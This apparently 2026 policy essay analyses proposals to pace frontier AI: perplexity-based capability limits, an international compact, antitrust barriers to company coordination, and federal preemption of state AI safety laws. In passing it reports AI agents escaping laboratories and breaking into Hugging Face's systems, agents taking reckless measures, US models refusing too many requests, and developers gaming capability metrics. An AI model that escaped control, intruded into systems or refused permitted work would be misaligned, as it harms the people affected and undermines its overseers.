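The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different approach on November 30, 2026. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which makes their position clearer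 than that of the attorneys general.

Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model works by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, and it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by what actually comes next. For a text of N pieces, if the model gave the correct pieces the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

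perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would forbid scores below some number.

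Perplexity is an attractive measure because it takes little computation, doesn't require experts to keep inventing harder tasks, and improves smoothly as developers train models on more data with more computing power. To compare companies fairly, an inspector would need a secret text that no model had seen, and would have to adjust for the different ways models divide text into pieces.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

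The last objection should worry the attorneys general most. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit on perplexity would naturally shift its computation to reinforcement learning. The signatories blame this form of training for agents that take reckless measures. A badly chosen limit could therefore produce more of the behavior they want Congress to stop.

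Perplexity would also be easy to game. A developer could submit a version of its model that, after later training, predicted ordinary text slightly worse but performed tasks just as well. An inspector could insist on testing every saved version, which would help with this but not with the shift to reinforcement learning. Perplexity might still work alongside other measures, such as tests of hacking or of how much AI research a model can do without people, but it would be a poor choice as the only measure.

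Kaplan and Pachocki also disagree about what drives progress, which affects verification. Kaplan mainly credits better algorithms, which inspectors can't count. Pachocki mainly credits computing power and thinks new algorithms are largely discovered along the way, which tends to be done by whoever has the most computers. But Kaplan also considers computation very important for research, so on either view, limiting the total number of chips a company uses for research could slow progress, even though a limit on each training run might not.

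### The Manchester Compact

Also on November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

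| Proposal | Who would agree | What they would agree to | Would it control the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional pause (June 2026) | Leading developers | A pause whose terms somebody can verify | Yes |
| Altman's forum (July 2026) | Countries and companies | Certification against safety standards | Only if the standards limited progress |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November 2026) | AI laboratories | Safeguards before models pass each limit on ability | Yes |
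| Manchester Compact (sought for 2027) | G20 governments | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | Not directly |

The compact has the right members but a less precise limit than OpenAI's proposal. Burnham's four subjects don't include the pace of AI development, though requiring people to direct any AI that improves itself would slow development if humans became the bottleneck. G20 declarations are political promises that no court enforces, and they need consensus, so a single reluctant government can weaken them.

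A compact that only required countries to disclose incidents would still be useful. American officials might have learned from it what happened at the Chinese laboratory that reported a similar escape, and governments can't set a sensible limit on AI while each knows only about its own accidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. The attorneys general would probably put national legislation first, since they want Congress to act immediately.

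### Would restraint help China?

Critics object that China would use any American slowdown to catch up. In an August letter, US senators warn that Chinese models are rapidly narrowing the gap and that unpredictable American restrictions give them an opening (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled. The senators add that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model during the July intrusion because American models refused too many of its requests.

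One company's share price is weak evidence, but the senators' main point, that a customer who can't count on an American model will look for another, is persuasive. However, it is an argument against sudden and secret restrictions in one country, while the fourth principle calls for *international* cooperation. Under a reciprocal agreement, Chinese laboratories would slow down as well.

The next objection is that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. It joined the convention and secretly ran a vast biological weapons program. Without inspections, any country's promise on AI would deserve little trust.

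How well inspections protect the leading country depends mainly on how long cheating takes to detect compared with the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both agree to pause AI development. If China secretly resumes work at full speed and inspectors notice after two months, the American lead shrinks to about four months, and the United States can resume its own work while still ahead. If detection takes a year, China will be about six months ahead by then. The agreement is therefore safest while the lead is large, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

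China would have its own doubts about an agreement to slow AI development. It is already behind, so American cheating would put it further behind, and keeping both countries in their current positions would favor the United States. American negotiators might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips or safety research. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and tens of thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. But inspectors who get close enough to see what a company is training may also learn its training methods, and neither government would want to expose its best methods to the other.

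Amodei has become more doubtful that a halt would hold. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, published on December 7, he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether it could last. He preferred alternatives including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The last two could slow Chinese developers without their consent, but they would also make Beijing less inclined to cooperate.

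### Why the states have to ask Washington

The Constitution forbids states to enter into treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for a compact with a foreign power. Courts have also limited state laws that interfere with foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. California could perhaps slow development inside its own borders, but it couldn't negotiate inspections of data centers in China. States can pass their own laws on matters such as incident reports, as three have, but international cooperation has to go through the federal government.

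Congress can't make a treaty alone, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the voting senators must approve them. President Trump was unlikely to try in September 2026. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he was resisting calls for a slowdown and had lashed out at Anthropic. Congress could still pay for research on verification, require the administration to report on negotiations, or pass a limit that took effect only once other countries adopted an equivalent one. The last option would address much of the objection about China, because American companies would face no limit until their rivals accepted the same terms.

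None of the leading bills goes that far:

- The Young–Cantwell bill would create an international coalition on AI standards. Common standards would help with the first step, a shared measure, but they wouldn't slow anyone down.
- The June draft of the Great American AI Act had a title on research and international cooperation. The sponsors took only the frontier title into the FRONTIER Act, whose duties apply to developers one by one. Its emergency orders could stop a dangerous model, but not set a pace for the industry.
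- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest on superintelligence. As introduced in 2025, it would have the Energy Department develop options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalization.

Progressive lawmakers have proposed banning superintelligent AI outright and stressed the importance of cooperating to control AI's development, according to *23州促國會監管AI 警告潛在風險* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper 星島日報. The ban would satisfy the second half of the principle and go further, since it would apply without proof that a particular superintelligence was harmful.

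### When rivals agree to slow down

If governments don't set the pace of AI development, companies might coordinate it themselves. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three state frontier AI laws urged laboratories to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But coordination between competitors is subject to antitrust law.

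The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to produce less can charge more, and courts treat the clearest agreements of this kind as illegal regardless of motive. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models resembles an agreement to produce less. Each company would save billions of dollars on training and could keep selling its existing model without fearing that a rival would make it obsolete, while customers would wait longer for a better one. Executives who join a criminal conspiracy under the act can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

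A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by its engineers, which the society defended on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe and left any exceptions to Congress. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would still compete on price and on everything below the limit. That argument might succeed, but few general counsels would want to risk a lawsuit over it.

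Two cases from the car industry show why enforcers can reasonably suspect that an agreement to go slowly will hurt the public, and why companies can reasonably worry that even an agreement that probably helps the public may bring an investigation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Fifty years later the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted, then closed the case after a few months without charges.

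The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop certain work whenever any of their models fails a safety test, considers four versions. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. Pachocki hopes for such slowdowns, and they are generally lawful because a company may delay its own product for its own reasons. In the second, companies promise one another to pause, which carries the most legal risk. In the third, they share an auditor, but they must still agree to obey it. In the fourth, the law requires the pause, so there is no private agreement to challenge.

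The attorneys general are asking for the fourth version. Companies may lobby for it together because courts protect joint petitions to the government. Altman and Brockman's proposal looks more like the second version, unless a government adopts the limits.

### What the clause on competition might cover

According to Connecticut Daily Intel, the attorneys general also called for "safeguards against anticompetitive behavior". The newspaper lists this demand directly after international cooperation on superintelligence, so the two may belong together in the letter. If they do, the clause would mean that companies must not use cooperation on safety as cover for a cartel. It could instead concern large developers that shut out smaller ones, or the industry's concentration in general. The official summaries omit the clause, so they don't show which meaning is correct.

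On the first reading, the clause would fit well with a narrow antitrust exemption, and Congress has a model for one. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can approve a voluntary agreement between competitors that serves national defense. Officials supervise the competitors' meetings, and companies that follow the agreement gain a defense against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An administration might try to use the act for AI without a new law, although a court could doubt that slowing a technology serves national defense.

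An antitrust exemption for AI could cover agreements on safety tests, limits on dangerous abilities and pauses after a failed test. It should exclude agreements on prices, wages, customers and the release of products that raise no serious safety issue. Federal antitrust officials could attend the companies' meetings and publish the agreed terms, and the exemption could expire after two or three years unless Congress renewed it. Without an expiry date, companies that benefited from weaker competition would have a strong incentive to conclude that the danger remained.

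Even with such a federal exemption, a company that slowed down could still face a suit under state antitrust law. The Defense Production Act avoids this problem by applying its defense to similar state laws, but that displaces state law, which the fifth principle forbids. The attorneys general could accept a small exception to that principle or promise not to sue over approved agreements, though their promise wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

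The other reading is that rules can help large firms without any secret agreement. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that spends $100 million. A large developer could sincerely support such a rule and still profit from it.

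Exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does, only partly solves this problem. Public funding for a challenger's first certification and a deadline for the certifier would each help more. Unlike certification, pacing holds back the leaders first, because it limits the most capable models, and it gives the companies behind them time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if they also controlled who may exceed the limit. A public body should therefore make that decision, and any developer that meets the safety conditions should be allowed to exceed the limit on the same terms.

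## State laws and state enforcement

Under the fifth principle, a federal law must not displace state AI laws, so an antitrust exemption that also bound the states would violate it. The principle also calls for what the Illinois Attorney General describes as "full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections". Congress can meet either requirement without the other, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to doing so. It would let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules, with some limits, but would bar states from adding their own rules in three areas.

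### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is *express* when Congress writes it into a statute and *implied* when a court infers it from a federal law. Courts infer it when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state law, as the Supreme Court decided in 2012 about an Arizona rule on registering immigrants. They also infer it when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose.

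The last of these grounds can apply even when Congress has acted to protect state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a 1987 Honda argued under local law that the car should have had an airbag. The federal statute expressly preserved claims of this kind, but federal rules let carmakers choose among several safety devices. The Supreme Court blocked the lawsuit because it would have defeated that choice.

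A federal AI law that didn't mention state law would therefore fall short of what the attorneys general want. It would need a clause that preserves stricter state rules and explicitly covers direct conflicts with federal rules. Otherwise, if a federal regulator let developers choose how to monitor their agents, a state that required one method might lose in court.

A federal ceiling, unlike a floor, bars states from requiring more than the national rule. Congress can separately decide whether state officials may enforce that rule, and existing laws include floors and ceilings both with and without state enforcement.

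| | State attorneys general can enforce the federal law | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| States can set stricter rules | Consumer finance (Dodd-Frank Act) | Minimum wage |
| Federal law displaces most state rules | Commercial email (CAN-SPAM Act) | Airline fares and services |

The signatories want AI to be treated like consumer finance, where states can enforce both federal law and their own laws. Each power is worth less without the other. If states could enforce only the federal AI law, they would be limited to whatever Congress had written, even if it included a computation threshold that missed dangerous models. They could not step in when federal officials ignored that law if they had the power to enforce only their own.

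### Children's privacy as a model

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) shows how states can enforce a federal law. The 1998 act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rules and enforces them. A state attorney general can also sue a company in federal court on behalf of the state's residents, seeking damages or an order to comply. The attorney general must normally notify the FTC first, and the FTC can join the case. While the FTC has a case against a company, a state can't sue that company over the same rule.

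In 2019 the FTC and New York Attorney General Letitia James jointly accused YouTube of collecting children's data without consent. Google, which owns YouTube, agreed to pay $170 million, including $34 million to New York. A second enforcer is most useful when the first is short of staff or unwilling to act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, names COPPA as a model for the June draft, arguing that having several enforcers keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

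COPPA is less helpful to the attorneys general on preemption because it overrides state laws inconsistent with it. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that families could still bring state claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids.

### From blocking a ban to demanding a law

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI, but not laws that support it. Supporters tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

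Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. On November 25 the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia sent a letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General published. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the attorneys general worried about scams, chatbots that feed delusions and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children. They warned that sweeping preemption could stop states from responding quickly to new risks. Reuters quoted James arguing that every state should make its own AI rules. The California Attorney General (2025) had argued in a separate letter on November 21 that preemption would deny all Americans the benefits of state experiments.

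Congress dropped the ban from the defense bill in December. Days later, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen Seglias). The order aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national standard (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for legislation to override many of those laws, but not the ones on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI, which the FRONTIER Act later exempted as well.

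The November letter offered to work with Congress on a substantive law, but it mainly asked Congress to leave the states alone. Now that the attorneys general want a statute, another year without one would be a failure.

The attorneys general want federal oversight without preemption, which weakens their bargaining position because preemption is the usual concession for a federal AI law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state law, until Trahan agreed in return for serious federal oversight. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from a group of organizations, similarly argues that Congress can pass the draft's worthwhile parts on their own merits. Congress could do so, but a minority that wants preemption has little reason to help.

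The harms have also changed. A state can deal largely on its own with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to children living there, but it has far less control over an agent that escapes from a laboratory in one state and attacks servers in another. The incidents that persuaded the attorneys general to ask for a federal law therefore also weaken their case for separate state laws.

The number of attorneys general who signed fell from 40 to 36 to 26 as the requests grew. But the letters had different organizers and subjects, so the decline doesn't show how many of them oppose a federal regime.

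### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Besides incident reports, the laws contain these requirements:

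- *A frontier AI framework.* Large developers must publish and follow one much like the FRONTIER Act's, including plans for keeping model weights secure, and review it at least once a year.
- *A report on each new model.* The developer must publish it by the day of release, with the model's intended uses and its risk assessments.
- *Protection for whistleblowers.* Illinois, like California, forbids retaliation and requires an anonymous internal channel. Both states also make developers tell employees their rights.
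- *Ownership filings.* New York and Illinois require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.
- *An annual outside audit.* Only Illinois requires this. Wilson Sonsini notes that both the audits and the framework requirement start there on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law.

Illinois's frontier AI law also preempts local rules, barring the state's cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, less than three months before Kwame Raoul signed the letter to Congress. The two positions are legally consistent because cities get their powers from the state, while states do not get theirs from Congress. But the practical reason for preempting local rules is that one rule is easier to follow than many, and developers give the same reason for preempting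 state laws.

The three laws let developers choose to follow a designated federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. A state could therefore enforce the federal rule even if Congress gave it no power to do so, as long as Congress had not displaced the state law.

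### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text forbids states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports to government. These areas roughly match the bill's own duties for developers. Unlike the preemption in the June draft, the ban has no end date.

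The bill doesn't define "new", and at least three readings are possible:

- *New compared with federal law.* State duties that repeat the federal ones would survive, and a state could keep enforcing them as its own law.
- *New since the bill became law.* All three state laws would survive as they stand, but no state could strengthen them. California couldn't extend its reporting rule to cover another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.
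- *Any duty that comes from a state.* The states would lose their rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports, along with the risk assessments in their reports on new models.

The third reading best fits the sponsors' promises. They want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But this reading makes the word "new" redundant, and courts try to give every word in a statute some effect. The sponsors could avoid years of litigation by deleting the word or by borrowing language from the federal law on medical devices, which bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones.

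Whistleblower protections would survive under any of these readings because Section 9 doesn't mention them. Ownership filings probably would too, although developers could argue otherwise because the clause on audits refers to "registration". The bill also expressly preserves laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on state governments' purchases of AI. Alabama could therefore continue to use its consumer-protection law against OpenAI.

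The exception for purchases might give states considerable influence over developers. A state could refuse to buy a chatbot for its employees unless the developer published an outside audit and promised to report escapes within a day. This would be weaker than a law, because a developer could decline and lose only that customer, but a state as large as California is hard to refuse.

Section 9 also restricts rules about disclosing and checking safety measures more clearly than rules requiring those measures. It would not expressly stop California from ordering developers to monitor agents during tests, as OpenAI has proposed, though a developer could still claim that the order conflicted with the federal scheme. To confirm that the monitoring was on, California would have to rely on its own investigators or a whistleblower, because it couldn't require a new outside audit. The drafters may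 not have noticed this gap.

The bill requires incident reports only about frontier models, but the preemption in Section 9 covers incidents involving any "AI model". If a highly capable Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped, federal law would not require a report, and on the third reading no state could require one either. Today's state laws would also miss this model because they use the same compute threshold, but state legislatures can currently lower their thresholds, and the bill would take away that option.

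Section 9 would also leave a gap in time, because it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. The government would have 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, California's existing framework rule could lapse that month, and the federal one might not bind anyone until March 2028. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that delays the preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty begins.

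### The June draft's broader preemption

The Great American AI Act draft would have displaced more state law for less time. According to Lori Trahan's office, it would have preempted state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, with exceptions for general laws, common-law claims, and laws on AI's use or deployment. The preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress acted, and DLA Piper points out that the federal duties on transparency and verification would have expired with it.

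The draft's definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that development and deployment cannot be separated in this way because all the core safety work happens during development. For example, a state might forbid employers to use a hiring tool that discriminates, but only the developer can retrain the model to stop it from discriminating. If the state ordered the retraining, it would be regulating development.

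Bullock found no consensus about which laws the clause would displace. Its key phrase, "specifically regulating", appears in no existing preemption statute, so courts would have had little precedent to follow. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption made it harmful overall. Bullock would accept preemption if Congress replaced each state rule it displaced with a strong federal one. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting that condition. For instance, it leaves in place California's law on summaries of training data, which Trahan's office expected the June draft to override.

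The table assumes that the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act protects none of the state duties.

| State duty | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Displaced | Displaced for three years |
| Report on each new model | Risk assessments displaced; the rest may survive | Probably displaced for three years |
| Report critical safety incidents | Displaced | Displaced for unreleased models; unclear for released ones |
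| Annual outside audit (Illinois) | Displaced | Displaced for work before release; otherwise unclear |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Survives | Unclear |
| File ownership information (New York and Illinois) | Probably survives | Unclear |

The draft's effect on incident reports is uncertain because it makes an exception for what happens after deployment. A state could have argued that the escape of a released model falls outside "development". The sponsors plainly expected otherwise, since their FAQ lists all three state laws among those the draft would "federalize".

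### Who can sue, and for how much

Both bills give state attorneys general a role in enforcement. The fines in this table are the highest that a court could impose.

| Law | Who can sue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | $10,000 per day |
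| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | US attorney general only | $10 million per violation per day |
| June draft | US and state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's penalties may be weaker than the states', partly because the state laws don't clearly cap the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. This difference could matter to a company that breaks several rules at once. However, the federal bills look much tougher on a single long violation. A developer that went 30 days without publishing its framework could owe up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the lapse as one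 violation.

State authority under the FRONTIER Act is still less than "full". State attorneys general can't enforce emergency orders, the bill's strongest power. Opting in is also supposed to follow procedures that the under secretary of commerce "may" write. An administration hostile to state enforcement could choose not to write them and then dispute whether anyone had validly opted in.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as under COPPA, a state would normally have to give notice before it sues, and the federal government could join the case. The most important limit is on overlapping lawsuits. COPPA only stops a state from starting a case after the federal government has sued, but the FRONTIER Act would also freeze a state's existing case over the same violation. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general who wanted to protect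 a company could sue it and agree to a small fine in a binding judgment, which might end the state's case for good.

The companies also complain that many states could sue over the same violation. The bill prevents this only if the federal government sues, and it is unclear from the text whether each state could collect the maximum. The sponsors could address both complaints by letting the states bring one joint case and requiring the federal government to join it instead of freezing it.

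### One standard or fifty

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue for a national standard mainly on the ground that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state tends to set the rule for the whole country. Texans then use products shaped by California's legislature, though they have no vote there. The Constitution gives them little protection. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

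The argument that protection shouldn't depend on where someone lives is strong support for a federal rule, but weaker support for a federal ceiling, which would stop states from going further. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would also protect everyone. A ceiling is justified only if a state's extra rules burden people in other states and that burden outweighs the extra safety, which those people also enjoy.

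The cost argument concerns duplicated and conflicting duties. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says supporters believe consistent national standards would reduce fragmentation and support innovation. So far, the frontier AI laws show little fragmentation. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day deadline. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national compliance standard. According to MultiState, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and calls this route to a national standard "reverse federalism".

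If 20 states each came to require their own version of Illinois's audit, a developer's safety staff could spend much of the year answering the same questions. Congress could prevent that without a general ban on state rules by requiring every state to accept an audit that meets the federal standard. This would still preempt state law to a small degree, so the attorneys general would have to make an exception to their principle to allow it.

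Bullock gives a better reason for federal rules, which is that states lack the capacity to run a complicated system. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient with their clients. In California, Elon Musk's AI company xAI complies with the law by publishing a minimal framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards. But this shows only that a federal regime would add something, and Congress can create one while leaving the state laws in place.

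The states reply first that they act faster, but their record is mixed. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while New York's will take more than a year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials concluded that the new law didn't require a report. The states were still ahead of Congress, which had not passed a frontier AI law.

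Their second argument is that states can experiment. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law. Illinois then added outside audits, which advocates had failed to get into the California and New York laws, and the FRONTIER Act also includes audits. States have clearly been a source of ideas, but they have been less useful as experiments because three nearly identical laws can't show which rules work best. The country would learn more if the laws differed more, but developers would also face higher costs, so the states can't fully claim both low costs and useful experiments.

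California's attorney general pointed out in November 2025 that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in the state despite its history of regulation. This suggests that regulation hasn't driven the industry away. But most of those companies were there before the state's frontier AI law existed, and founders care about universities and investors as well as rules.

The states' last argument, that Congress has failed to act, is persuasive against a ban that puts nothing in place of state law. It is much less persuasive against the FRONTIER Act, because passing the Act would end that failure, though its duties would take effect later. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) nevertheless reported that state leaders feared the June draft would stop them from dealing with AI's worst effects. Congress may also neglect a law after passing it, and a permanent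 ceiling on state law would then stop states from correcting its mistakes. A ceiling that expired unless Congress renewed it would address this risk, provided the federal duties remained in force.

### Can Colorado hold both positions?

In a separate letter during the 2025 fight over the ban on state laws, Phil Weiser of Colorado defended something close to the sponsors' bargain. He argued that the best framework "would, in most areas, preempt state authority" while keeping state enforcement. He warned of a "patchwork quilt" of obligations and cited Colorado's own AI law as an example because of the costs it imposed on businesses that use AI in hiring.

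Weiser's two positions are consistent on enforcement. Both also hold that Congress shouldn't ban state laws without replacing them with a real framework, which Weiser's letter called a mistake. But the September 2026 letter rules out preemption even in a law that creates a framework, where Weiser had thought it appropriate.

The words "in most areas" allow exceptions, so Weiser could want states to give up their hiring laws but keep their frontier safety laws. That would be strange, though, because the argument for a single rule is strongest for frontier models. The same frontier model serves the whole country, whereas a hiring law can apply to employers in one state.

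More likely, Weiser doubts that Congress will produce the "robust and protective" framework that was a condition for accepting preemption. Someone with that doubt could reasonably ask for no preemption at first and accept some later if the federal rules were strong. Weiser may also have supported the letter as a whole while disagreeing with part of it, as people who sign joint letters often do.

The FRONTIER Act would be a good test of that explanation. It preempts state law in three areas, a scope far narrower than "most", and gives attorneys general much of the enforcement power Weiser asked for. Weiser could still object to the year in which no framework duty applies and to the federal power to freeze state lawsuits. With both fixed, the bill could meet the standard in Weiser's own letter but would still fail the one in the letter Weiser signed with 25 colleagues. Weiser's second and final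 term ends in January 2027, so a successor will probably decide Colorado's position on the next bill.
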